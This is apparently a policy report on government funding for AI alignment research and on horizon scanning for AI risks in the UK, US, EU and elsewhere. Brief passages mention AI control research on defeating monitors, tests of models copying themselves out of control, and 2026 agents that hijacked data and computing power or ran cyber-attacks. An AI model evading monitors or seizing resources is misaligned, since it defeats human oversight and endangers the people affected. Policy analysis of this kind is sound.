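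Money seems to have been scarcer than good ideas. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist at the time, wrote in a social media post that his team had found about 100 very promising applications but was £13m to £17m short of what it needed. The donors who joined later added £12m.

Three of the grants show the range of the work. LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Bengio also sits on the fund's advisory board, which guides its research focus, but a separate board makes the awards. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the theory of incentives to AI systems. One of their questions is what happens when designers can make a system forget things, which employers cannot do to employees.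 At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results may be easier to predict. They hope to steer training towards a well-aligned model rather than a simpler, misaligned one.

A company with a product to improve would not obviously take on any of these projects, so the portfolio fits the case for public funding quite well. The recommended project lengths fit less well with advocates' argument that governments can wait longer than companies for results. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends that projects funded directly by AISI last only four to six months, and that projects in the programme generally last 6 to 24 months. A team could hardly develop a new theory of training in six months, although it might finish one useful part.

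The rules also did little to support the training of new researchers. Grants could pay a PhD student for work on the project but not for a whole four-year PhD, and applicants could not charge training costs to the grant. Instead, the fund mostly drew established academics from other subjects into alignment, which is a quick way to increase the number of people in the field.

The fund also did not guarantee that everyone would benefit from the results. Researchers own what they invent, and the Alignment Project gets a free licence to use it. Their right to publish depends on the donor and the project. Companies may receive investment in exchange for shares instead of a grant, and their investors might prefer to keep a valuable method private. If governments fund safety research because knowledge is a public good, they should normally require publication, except for findings that would help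 an attacker.

### Why the second round did not open

When ministers announced the 60 grants in February 2026, they promised a second round would open that summer. By August, AISI had written on the fund's website that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026" but expected to run other academic grant programmes (UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*).

AISI gave no reason in the notice. Two things had changed, and either could explain the decision. One was money. In February the government had described £27m as available, but by August AISI had reported awarding more than £27m in the first round alone, so a second round would have needed new donations or a new Treasury grant.

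The other was staff. Irving left AISI, for family reasons according to his *Reflections on AISI*, and moved back to California to start a non-profit alignment organisation. Two other members of the AISI team that had run the Alignment Project are also founders, and more were due to follow, according to their announcement, *Resolution (fka Sequent)*. They hope to raise $100m to $150m at first, several times the size of the British fund, and to employ 40 to 80 people within two years.

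Nobody involved has said that these departures stopped the second round. But reviewing 800 proposals and advising 101 applicants took a lot of expert time, and would be hard to repeat without the people who did it. Alignment research as a whole may have lost little, because the same people are still working on the same problem with the prospect of more money. The British government lost more, because it had promised researchers a second chance to apply and some of them may have planned around it.

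### Other British programmes

The first grant scheme from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the Systemic Safety Grants, funded research on society's ability to cope with AI rather than on the design of the models. The government announced £8.5m for it at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. One aim was to find out what could go wrong when many AI systems interact in financial markets, hospitals or energy grids. AISI chose 20 projects, which it listed as under way in *Grants*.

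In March 2025 the UK AI Security Institute opened a Challenge Fund, with grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for work on misuse, safeguards and related problems. Applicants had to propose research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". This condition is a sensible way to keep public money from replacing other funding, but every applicant has an incentive to claim to meet it.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs high-risk research for the British government, runs a £59m programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme originally aimed to get mathematical guarantees about what an AI system would do. For example, if an AI controlled part of an electricity grid, engineers would write a model of the grid and a precise rule, such as that the voltage must stay within certain limits. The AI's designers would then have to supply a proof, which a simple program could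 check, that the AI would keep to the rule.

ARIA hired mathematicians to create languages for writing such models, rules and proofs. It had also planned machine-learning research to build the AI itself, but this is no longer a main part of the programme. ARIA's *Funded projects* now describes the aim as using "fleets of AI agents" to model and verify critical systems. General-purpose models have become much better at programming and mathematics since the programme began, which probably made a specially built system less necessary.

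The change also means that the programme's success would no longer be an AI that people have strong reasons to trust, but power stations and computer networks that are harder to break, whether the attacker is a criminal or an AI agent that has escaped its developer's control. This goal is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's idea of resilience than to alignment. Some of the original work continues, including a project at Oxford on certifying AI agents, but ARIA has closed other projects and opened a new round of funding for cybersecurity. A director who can change course like this avoids spending several more years on an outdated plan, but the public may get a different kind of safety from the one it was first offered.

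### The October 2026 Budget

The British government promised AISI an additional £120m in the autumn 2026 Budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes the purpose as testing new AI systems, researching their capabilities and risks, and developing technical standards. It does not mention grants to outside researchers.

The Treasury also did not say how many years AISI's £120m has to cover, although it specified three years for a £23m grant to a new institute studying the economic effects of AI. The £120m would come to £40m a year over three years, or £24m a year over five.

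The trade association techUK's *Budget Bytes* puts the whole AI security package at more than £415m, so AISI's share is a little under 30%. The other £295m is for defences against biological and cyber threats:

- £165m for biosecurity, including £100m for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats;
- £60m for a National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents to defend British networks;
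- £70m for a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

OpenAI and Anthropic will also give the biosecurity laboratory up to £200m in credits for their models, twice its public budget. These programmes could reduce the damage from a misused or uncontrolled AI system, but none is research on making AI systems do what people intend. The government also set aside no money for its plan to develop a market in independent checks of AI systems, although techUK reports that a separate procurement scheme may buy some of these checks.

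### The United States

The closest American equivalent to the Alignment Project began earlier and was smaller. In 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic science, started a grant programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems with two charitable funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. They planned to award $20m over two years. Applicants had to define safe behaviour for a whole system, such as a robot and the people around it, and show mathematically or experimentally that the system met that standard. The first 11 projects received $10.9m. The solicitation provided for only one more round, which closed in January 2024.

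According to NSF's *Super Intelligence*, the agency invests more than $700m a year in AI research of all kinds. The safety programme's $10m a year was equivalent to about 1.4% of that. Other NSF grants may also have improved safety without being labelled as safety research.

The foundation's general budget now matters more to safety researchers than any special programme. Liu (2026) reports in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* that the foundation received about $8.8bn in each of the 2025 and 2026 budgets, and that the President requested only $4.0bn for 2027. Congress makes the final decision, but some damage can occur first. A researcher at the University of North Carolina told Liu that many professors there had not recruited anyone new the previous year.

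Research awards may also become less predictable. Kovac (2026) explains in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that a proposed rule would let political appointees, rather than other scientists, choose which proposals to fund. Lawmakers also asked the President's science adviser about nearly $1bn in delayed NSF grants. Few researchers would start a five-year project on deception in AI systems if a new official might cancel it in the second year.

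The much larger sum in recent American announcements is $5bn for the Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up scientific research in fields such as nuclear energy and biotechnology. The money pays for scientific datasets, research awards and facilities. It funds research done with AI, so it should not be counted as spending on AI safety. Some of it will come from NSF's own budget, which might leave less for safety.

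### Canada, the European Union and Singapore

Canada announced C$50m over five years for its AI Safety Institute in 2024 and gave part of the research to CIFAR, an established research organisation. In February 2026 CIFAR committed C$1m to four Canadian projects within Britain's Alignment Project. Each project gets C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Two of the four went to researchers at Amii, an Alberta institute (Amii, 2026).

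In practice, Canada contributed to the pooled fund by joining a British competition and paying for the Canadian winners, rather than giving British officials money to spend wherever they liked. A national government can defend this arrangement to its taxpayers more easily than a gift to a world fund, but the arrangement does not help a strong applicant from a country that has contributed nothing, unless another donor pays.

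The European Union has funded research through contracts as well as grants. In 2025 the European Commission's AI Office invited bids for contracts worth about €9m to help it assess dangers from general-purpose models, including loss of control. The Commission enforces the EU's AI law, so it needs specific tests by set dates. A contract suits this better than a grant because the buyer can specify the product and refuse to pay for anything else, but it is a poor way to look for ideas that no official has thought of.

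In 2024 Singapore made an existing university centre its AI safety institute. The government had announced S$50m in 2022 for the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, to work on privacy and other technologies that help people trust digital systems. Using an existing centre saves time, but only part of the Digital Trust Centre's budget is for the safety of advanced AI.

### Announced, awarded and spent

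A government can announce a sum years before any researcher receives it. The table gives the latest stage that each programme has clearly reached.

| Programme | Sum | Period | Purpose | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Alignment Project | Over £27m | Projects of roughly 6 to 24 months | Alignment and control | Awarded to over 60 projects |
| UK Systemic Safety Grants | £8.5m | Announced in 2024 | Society's resilience to AI | Awarded to 20 projects, probably not the full sum |
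| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £59m | Several years | Formal proofs about critical systems | Partly awarded |
| AISI, autumn 2026 Budget | £120m | Not stated | Testing, research and standards | Announced |
| Rest of the Budget's AI security package | £295m | Not stated | Biological and cyber defence | Announced |
| NSF Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20m | 2023 and 2024 | Safety of systems that learn | $10.9m awarded in the first round |
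| US Genesis Mission | $5bn | Not stated | Science done with AI, not safety | Announced |
| Canada's AI Safety Institute | C$50m | Five years | Safety research and testing | Partly awarded |
| EU AI Office contracts | About €9m | From 2025 | Assessing dangerous models | Put out to tender |
| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre | S$50m | From 2022 | Digital trust, including AI safety | Announced |

Adding up the rows could overstate the total, because Canada's four grants may also be part of the Alignment Project's £27m. The periods differ too much to compare annual spending fairly.

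The amount spent is harder to find. The Alignment Project normally pays for each month's work after it is done, so a two-year project that started in March 2026 and spent its money evenly would have received less than half by the end of the year. Even the full £27m is about a tenth of the $356m that, on the rough estimate given earlier, Anthropic may have spent on computing for safety research in half a year.

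### What the money has produced so far

The best-documented results come from the UK AI Security Institute's own laboratory, which has had longer to work than most of the grantees and has recruited more than 100 technical staff. Its researchers published a large study in *Science* of how AI models persuade people. They also compared the hacking abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with those of the leading closed ones. In 2026 they reported that the latest open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. For ministers, this means that if a closed model becomes dangerously good at hacking, the country may have less than half a year to prepare before criminals can download something similar.

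In 2024 AISI also released Inspect, free software for running tests on AI models. METR used it for its January 2026 figures on task length. Inspect is a clear example of a public good, because each testing group would otherwise have had to build its own software, and few would have made theirs good enough for others to use.

Government-funded research may have influenced how companies monitor their AI agents. This would be its most important result, but it is also the hardest to attribute. When AISI began to study AI control, Irving recalls, no developer had control measures in place, so his colleagues had to simulate them. One team built defences against a misbehaving AI and another tried to get past them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since installed monitors that check what their AI agents have been doing. Irving does not claim that AISI's research caused this. Other groups were working on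 control at the same time, and the companies had strong reasons of their own to watch their agents. AISI can reasonably claim to have worked on the problem before the companies acted on it.

Irving also changed his mind about the value of research outside companies. When he left Google DeepMind, he thought that most useful safety research needed a company's models and computing power. He now thinks that companies' safety teams choose from a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because of groupthink, and that independent researchers might find one that works. He has an interest in this view because he has started an independent organisation, but he has also worked both inside and outside companies.

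There is much less to report from the grants. The Alignment Project's teams have had less than a year, too little time for most academic papers to appear. The large number of applications shows only that researchers want the money. Neither AISI nor any other funder in the table appears to have published an independent evaluation of what its safety grants achieved. This is understandable for programmes that began in 2026, but less so for the American programme, which made its first grants in 2023.

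Some benefits of this funding don't show up in a list of papers. A physicist who spends a year on alignment may stay in the field for twenty years, and officials who read 800 proposals learn a lot about what researchers can and cannot do. The members of the Alignment Project team who left to found Resolution took some of this knowledge with them.

### How to tell whether a programme worked

AISI plans to check whether each team delivered what it promised. That would catch a team that did nothing with the money, but it would not establish whether a project improved safety or would have gone ahead without the grant.

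The test suggested earlier, following applicants who narrowly missed a grant, would work well for the Alignment Project. Of the 101 shortlisted proposals, 41 went unfunded, although AISI's reviewers had liked them and its sponsors had helped to improve them. Suppose 48 of the 60 funded projects (80%) are complete after two years. If about 33 of the 41 unfunded projects have also been completed with money from elsewhere, the completion rates are the same and the fund has mostly replaced other donors. If only eight (about 20%) have been completed, the grants were probably responsible for about 36 of the completed projects. The true number would be somewhat lower, because the panel presumably chose the stronger proposals. AISI could reduce that error by comparing only projects that scored just above and just below the funding cutoff. It would have to start soon, while it can still find the unsuccessful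 applicants and ask what they did next.

Judging whether the research was useful requires different evidence for different kinds of work. For a testing method, a funder could ask whether it finds faults in models unfamiliar to its inventors, and whether developers use it before they release a product. A theory could be judged by whether it predicts something researchers did not already know about how a model will behave after training. A proof that a popular safety method cannot work would also be a success, even though it would give companies nothing to adopt, because it would stop people from relying on the method.

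Funders could ask reviewers with no connection to the programme to make these judgments three to five years after the awards, and publish the failures as well as the successes. A fund that backs speculative ideas should expect most of its projects to fail. If nearly all of the 60 projects are rated successes, AISI was probably too cautious in choosing them or too generous in marking them.

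## How governments scan the horizon for AI risks

Safety research can take years to produce results, so officials need some idea of which dangers will arrive first. Horizon scanning looks for possibilities that nobody has yet listed. Forecasting estimates when a listed possibility will happen, or how likely it is. Risk assessment combines the likelihood of a danger with the harm it would cause, so ministers can compare dangers.

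A horizon scanner might notice a paper in which an AI agent rewrites its attack software after an antivirus program blocks it. A forecaster would estimate the chance that criminals will have such an agent within two years. A risk assessor would ask what the agent could do to hospitals with old computers, and whether that danger deserves more money than flooding does.

### One scan from start to finish

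Suppose a government wants early warning of AI agents that could break into a water company's control systems without human help. A small team in its science ministry runs the horizon scan.

The team spends a month gathering signals from research papers, developers' safety reports, accounts of recent hacks and prices on criminal forums. Some of this work is automated. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an AI Incidents Monitor that collects press reports of harm involving AI. By the end of the month the team has 300 items, many of which mean nothing.

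Next, the team merges duplicates, groups related items and scores each group for novelty, plausibility and possible harm, which leaves 12 groups that deserve a closer look. A scan can easily go wrong at this stage, because the signs of a real surprise often look implausible at first. To guard against this, the team can let any member keep an item that the others would drop, and can review the rejected items again six months later.

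The team then asks 20 experts, including hackers, water engineers and AI researchers, about the 12 groups. It uses the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed in the 1950s for the US Air Force. Each expert separately and anonymously estimates the year in which an agent will first be able to break into half the sites it attacks. In the first round, the median answer is 2030, and the middle half of the answers range from 2028 to 2035.

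The organiser sends everyone these results and the reasons behind the earliest and latest dates. A water engineer has explained that many pumps are too old to connect to a network. An AI researcher has described a test in which agents already completed most of the steps. Everyone answers again. The middle answer moves to 2029, and half the answers now fall between 2028 and 2031.

Anonymity lets a junior engineer contradict a famous professor, and lets the professor change her mind without embarrassment. But the range of answers can narrow without becoming more accurate, since some people move towards the middle just to agree with the others. The organiser can check for this by asking everyone who changed an answer which argument persuaded them. If all 20 experts share a mistaken assumption, further rounds will only make them more confident.

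The team turns the results into a few scenarios, short descriptions of possible futures. In one, water companies replace their old equipment before capable agents become common. In another, criminals download a capable agent for free and attack 50 companies on the same day. Officials test their emergency plan against each scenario. A plan that depends on help from one software supplier might work if one company is attacked but would fail if 50 are attacked at once.

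To find out which scenario is approaching, the team chooses indicators, such as the longest hacking task an agent can complete in a test. It sets a threshold for each indicator before seeing the results, because officials could otherwise find a reason to wait for the next result.

Finally, a named official becomes responsible for the response. For example, once an indicator crosses its threshold, the head of water security might have 30 days to order companies to disconnect certain equipment. Without such a person, nobody has to act on the scan's findings.

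### How much warning an indicator gives

If an indicator doubles at a steady rate, officials can calculate how long they have before it reaches a dangerous level:

lead time = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current level)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still to come. Suppose agents can now complete hacking tasks that take a skilled person one hour, and breaking into the water company would take that person 16 hours. Going from 1 to 16 takes four doublings (2, 4, 8, 16), so if each takes six months, the government has 24 months before agents can break in.

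The answer changes a good deal if any of the inputs is wrong:

| What changes | Doubling time | Current level | Threshold | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 6 months | 1 hour | 16 hours | 24 months |
| Progress is twice as fast | 3 months | 1 hour | 16 hours | 12 months |
| Progress is half as fast | 12 months | 1 hour | 16 hours | 48 months |
| Agents are already better than tests show | 6 months | 2 hours | 16 hours | 18 months |
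| Agents are worse than tests show | 6 months | 30 minutes | 16 hours | 30 months |
| The danger begins sooner | 6 months | 1 hour | 8 hours | 18 months |
| The danger begins later | 6 months | 1 hour | 32 hours | 30 months |

An error in the doubling time changes the estimated lead time by the same proportion, while a factor-of-two error in the current level or the threshold changes it by only one doubling. Officials therefore gain most from measuring the speed of progress when a danger is several doublings away. When it is only one doubling away, they need to know the current level, because agents twice as good as the tests show would already have reached the threshold.

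Errors can also add up. The warning would shrink to six months if all three unfavourable changes in the table applied, and grow to six years if all three favourable ones did. Of METR's two doubling times for software tasks, seven months would give 28 months of warning and 89 days would give just under 12 months.

The formula also assumes that the doubling time stays the same. If each doubling took 20% less time than the one before, the four doublings would take 6, 4.8, 3.8 and 3.1 months, or less than 18 months in total. This could happen if AI began to speed up its own development.

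Some of the warning time passes before anyone sees the measurement. If a developer uses a model internally for four months before release, and outside testers take another two months to publish their results, only 18 of the 24 months are left.

A government can also work backwards from the danger level to decide when to start work. Suppose the danger begins when agents can complete 16-hour tasks, and water companies need 12 months to protect themselves. If the length of task agents can complete doubles every six months, the companies have to start two doublings earlier, when agents can complete four-hour tasks. If it doubles every three months, they have to start four doublings earlier, at one-hour tasks, which in this example means immediately. A sensible threshold for action is therefore often far below the level at which harm begins.

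METR usually reports the length of task that a model completes half the time. An attacker who can try thousands of companies may accept a much lower success rate, so a model could be dangerous before it succeeds half the time.

### Scenarios and risk registers

The UK Government Office for Science, which advises ministers and teaches foresight methods to other officials, wrote its AI 2030 scenarios in 2023, ahead of the Bletchley summit. With outside experts, its staff identified five uncertainties: how capable AI would be, who would own and control it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how countries would deal with one another. They combined different answers to these questions into five scenarios. In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", highly autonomous models that anyone can download cause serious harm through misuse and accidents. In "AI Disappoints", progress is slow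 and investors lose interest.

The office did not assign probabilities to these futures, because it wanted other departments to test policies against them. A minister could ask, for example, whether a law aimed at a few large companies would still work if thousands of people ran powerful models themselves. But choosing the scenarios takes a lot of judgement. If each of the five uncertainties had only three possible answers, there would be 243 combinations, and a policy that worked in all five scenarios might fail in one of the other 238.

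The OECD has no power over AI developers, so its foresight work mainly gives member governments a shared list of things to prepare for. In 2024 its Expert Group on AI Futures chose ten priority benefits, ten priority risks and ten policy areas. A later OECD paper describes four paths to 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues at its present rate or accelerates. This simpler design makes indicators easier to choose, because officials can compare each year's measurements with the four paths.

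The UK's National Risk Register is the public version of a secret risk assessment that the Cabinet Office coordinates. For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", then score its likelihood and impact on five-point scales. They estimate the likelihood of an accident or natural disaster over five years, and of a deliberate attack over two.

This method suits floods and power cuts better than it suits advanced AI. A danger that might arrive in eight years falls outside both periods. The highest category for deaths begins at about 1,000, so a disaster that kills 2,000 people gets the same score as one that kills 20 million. The 2023 register also classed AI as a chronic risk, meaning a continuing problem rather than a sudden event, and the government assesses chronic risks separately. AI fits neither category neatly, because its capabilities grow over years but an AI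 agent could cause a disaster within hours.

In the United States, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the Department of Homeland Security and FEMA, the federal disaster agency, to assess dangers that could set back civilisation worldwide over the next 30 years. RAND carried out the first assessment, published in October 2024. It reviewed existing studies of six hazards: AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, abrupt climate change, asteroid and comet impacts, and supervolcanoes. It treated AI partly as something that could make other hazards worse, for instance by helping someone create a pandemic virus.

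Evidence about catastrophic risks is uneven. Astronomers can count asteroids and calculate their orbits, but estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe still depend heavily on opinion. Another problem is that the act requires a new report only every ten years. That may be often enough for volcanoes, but a measure of AI that doubles every six months grows about a millionfold in a decade.

### Measurements and scientific reviews

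The UK's AI Security Institute can supply some of the measurements that scenarios and registers lack. In December 2025 it published the first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of its own tests on more than 30 models. Because it had given similar tasks to successive models, it could plot how fast they were improving at hacking, laboratory science and working without supervision, and how long their safeguards withstood attack. It also tested some of the skills a model would need to escape human control, such as copying itself to another computer. Unlike a Delphi panel, which collects expert opinion, the institute measures models directly. The main limitation of this approach is that a test can only measure a danger somebody has already thought of.

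Governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report. More than 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio worked on the 2026 edition, with an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and several international organisations. The report summarises existing research on what general-purpose AI can do, what harm it might cause and how well safeguards work, but does not recommend policies. Yearly editions proved too slow for such a fast-moving subject, so the team issued two shorter updates in late 2025.

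The UN General Assembly established a separate scientific panel in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February, over American objections. Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and must produce an annual summary for a UN meeting on AI governance. Their remit excludes military uses.

The UN panel includes countries that build no frontier models but will be affected by them. Bengio's group focuses more narrowly on safety. Neither tests models itself. Both rely on what companies, universities and national institutes publish, so they will probably miss a danger if no one has published evidence of it.

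### The Pentagon's committee on future AI

Congress wanted the American armed forces to look beyond the AI models they already use. Senator Mike Rounds proposed an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" in a July 2025 bill. Lawmakers included a version of it in that year's National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law on defence policy, and named it the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee.

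The law gives the committee an unusually direct mandate for horizon scanning. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) requires the committee to write a policy for systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including those that approach AGI. It must also analyse which technologies could lead to AGI, what rival countries are likely to build, and how commanders could override an AI system. The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, and its members include the second-ranking officers of the military services.

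The committee must meet at least every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. The main report must be unclassified and public, although it may have a classified annex. The committee then has 11 months to act on its findings before it closes at the end of 2027.

The Secretary of Defense had to set up the committee by 1 April 2026, but there is no public evidence that he met the deadline. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), published six days later, describes the committee's duties without indicating whether it existed. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary for LawAI, found no public evidence by 30 June that the Pentagon had established the committee or that the committee had met. The department does not have to announce either step, so it may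 have met the deadline without disclosing it.

Even a committee that started on time might meet only three or four times before its report was due. Basumallik and colleagues also point out that Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own. They worry that its senior members will pass the work to subordinates, who could write a report that satisfies Congress but avoids the difficult disagreements.

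The recent history of another Pentagon group makes this worry more credible. The Responsible AI Working Council, which helps parts of the department use AI safely, held no meetings from late 2024 until August 2025. In February 2026 the office that runs it had filled only three of its ten positions, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), which covers a report by Congress's auditors. The auditors warned that the council could lapse again because it had no charter setting how often it should meet. The futures committee is better protected because the law requires it to meet quarterly, but that requirement alone would not provide it with analysts.

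Some members of Congress have tried to strengthen this work. In March 2026, Senator Jim Banks sent the Secretary of Defense a list of questions for the committee and requested a staff briefing within 60 days. One question was how the United States would detect a secret Chinese AI project (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). Banks suggested tracking electricity use, cooling, chip shipments and building layouts, and asked how China might hide them. These signs could be valuable because they do not depend on a developer's honesty, but they show only that someone is using a lot of computing power, not what the resulting model can do.

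An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee in June 2026 proposed a separate "AGI Preparedness Initiative" within the Pentagon's existing AI programme. This could be a more permanent arrangement than a committee that closes in 2027.

### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, after meeting the heads of the largest American AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). The White House released few details at the time. Accounts of the force's mandate came from a copy of the charter that the *Wall Street Journal* and *Politico* described, according to UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US*.

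The task force's scope is wider than the Pentagon committee's. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists risks to banks, energy, transport, farming, emergency services, water supplies and biosecurity. The task force has 120 days to send the President and his chief of staff a report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties and standards for advanced models. The report must also cover the harm overregulation could do.

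The 120 days began on 15 October, when the task force adopted its charter at its first meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The report is therefore due around 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the Pentagon committee's. This is quick by government standards, but at METR's faster rate, the length of tasks AI agents can complete would grow to about two and a half times its starting level over those 120 days.

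The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of outside experts, will provide much of the analysis. The task force also plans to have companies warn the government early about "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues", according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. A jailbreak is a trick for getting past a model's safeguards.

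This warning system could be more useful for scanning than the report itself. It would give officials a steady supply of signals from inside the companies, where new models first misbehave, and might save some of the months they lose by waiting for a public release. How much time it saves depends on what companies choose to send. The first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, although the charter raises the possibility of a legal duty to report. For now, the task force's leaders have told companies that they will not tolerate "delayed notification", but this warning does not specify how late a report has to be or what they would do about it.

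Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary for research and engineering, will build the system. His post also gives him a seat on the Pentagon's futures committee, so the military planners could in principle see the companies' warnings. Congress required that committee but did not fund it. The task force has the President's attention, but Congress has not authorised it, as Representative Lori Trahan complained, so a future president could close it at once.

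### Who has to respond

The EU's system links warnings most directly to legal powers. Under the AI Act, a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can send a "qualified alert" to the European Commission's AI Office if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the legal test for "systemic risk". The panel must identify the developer and explain its evidence. The Commission may then demand documents, test the model and, if necessary, order the developer to restrict or withdraw it, but an alert does not oblige it to act.

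The same law uses computing power as an indicator of risk. It presumes that a model may pose systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will, so the warning can arrive before training ends. Computing power is easier to measure than danger, but it is an imperfect guide. As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with fewer calculations, so some dangerous models could fall below the threshold. The panel can alert the Commission to those models too.

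Most other systems leave more distance between the warning and the response:

| System | Main output | Who is expected to respond |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2030 scenarios | Five possible futures | Any UK department that chooses to use them |
| UK National Risk Register | Scores for likelihood and impact | A lead department for each risk |
| AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* | Test results over time | Nobody in particular |
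| US catastrophic risk assessment | A report every ten years | Homeland Security and FEMA, which must plan how to meet people's basic needs in a catastrophe |
| Pentagon futures committee | A public report by 31 January 2027 | The Pentagon, with Congress watching |
| Super Intelligence Force | A report within 120 days, and a channel for companies' warnings | The President |
| EU scientific panel | Alerts about particular models | The European Commission, if it decides to |
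| OECD foresight | Lists of priorities and four paths to 2030 | Member governments, voluntarily |
| International AI Safety Report and UN panel | Reviews of the evidence | Governments, voluntarily |

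## Whether the scanning was right and whether anyone acted on it

Horizon scanning is worth paying for only if officials can foresee dangers and governments act differently as a result. The best evidence on accuracy comes from Britain, where officials wrote down their expectations about AI in 2023 and have tested models ever since. Most of the evidence on action comes from 2026, when a powerful new model and a series of runaway AI agents tested governments' preparations.

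### The 2023 papers three years later

The British government published three papers on the subject shortly before the Bletchley summit. *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) drew on more than 50 experts and looked as far ahead as 2030. *Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025* is easier to check because its period has ended. The third, *Frontier AI*, was a discussion paper for the summit. Many of the outcomes appear in the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a revision of scenarios officials first drew up in 2023.

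| Expectation in October 2023 | Position by autumn 2026 | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models would almost certainly become more capable | They did | Right, but easy |
| Up to 2025, AI would more likely amplify existing risks than create wholly new ones | The best-known cases were espionage and fraud | Probably right |
| AI systems might carry out cyber-attacks by themselves | AI agents did so | Right, but undated |
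| Demand for high-quality text to train models would exceed supply by 2026 | Officials thought public text might run out before 2030 | Too early |
| Open-source models would not catch up with the leaders | They were a few months behind | Right, but less reassuring than it sounded |
| New companies would reach the frontier within 18 months, perhaps including Amazon and Apple | Officials' list of leading developers had gained xAI and three Chinese companies | Right about newcomers, but not about which ones |
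| AGI would arrive between 2025 and 2070, or never | Officials still described it as a future system | Almost impossible to get wrong |

The vaguest statements were the most accurate. A range from 2025 to never reflected how much the experts disagreed, but it was too wide for a minister to plan around.

The forecast about training data was the clearest error. Officials had cautioned that developers might use synthetic data or other material instead of text, but a minister who took the forecast literally would have expected progress to slow by 2026 and might have put off preparing for more capable models.

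The experts were right about open-source models but didn't say how many months they lag behind the best closed ones, which police forces need to know more than whether the gap will ever close. The Government Office for Science cites an estimate that an open model matches the best closed ones after about three months. For hacking, the AI Security Institute put the delay at four to seven months.

One of the UK government's 2023 scenarios came close to the events of 2026. In it, AI agents hijack data and computing power to finish their tasks. The scenario takes place in the late 2020s, and open-source developers build the agents. The real agents came earlier, from OpenAI and Anthropic. Who builds the agents matters because a government worried about anonymous developers would concentrate on models that anyone can download, and might pay little attention to tests inside the large companies.

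The assessment up to 2025 also looks sound. Officials expected online crimes such as fraud, cyber-attacks and child sexual abuse images to be the most likely and most harmful risks, according to a summary in Job Market Monitor's *AI capabilities and risks in UK* (2023). In 2025 Anthropic reported that AI had done 80% to 90% of the work in a Chinese spying campaign, and that North Koreans were using AI to fraudulently get jobs at large American companies. Both are old crimes that AI made faster and cheaper. But two reports from one company are not enough to show which kind of risk did the most harm.

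Nobody can yet judge how accurate the forecasts of catastrophe are. The UK government described a catastrophic loss of control as a "hypothetical and hotly disputed risk", and it has not happened. If the chance were 1% a year, three years would pass without a catastrophe 97% of the time, and if it were 0.1% a year, 99.7% of the time. Three years without a catastrophe are therefore almost no help in deciding which estimate is better.

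### How the 2030 scenarios aged

Scenarios without probabilities cannot be right or wrong in the way a forecast can, but events can still fall outside the range they cover. For the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), officials gave each of five uncertainties two extreme outcomes, making 32 combinations. They removed the implausible ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and interesting.

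Officials had set the bottom of their capability scale for 2030 at systems that answer one request at a time under human oversight. By June 2026, they wrote that AI systems were already working with a high degree of autonomy. They replaced the scenario "AI Disappoints" with "Slow Burn" because they no longer thought AI was likely to disappoint conclusively. A department that had used the old scenario as its cautious case would have based its plans on outdated assumptions.

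Officials also changed the scenario with the most capable AI. Its safety score fell from four out of five to one, partly because they merged it with another scenario in which safety was already poor. But they added a more hopeful scenario, in which researchers make significant progress on safety and highly capable AI has not yet replaced most human workers.

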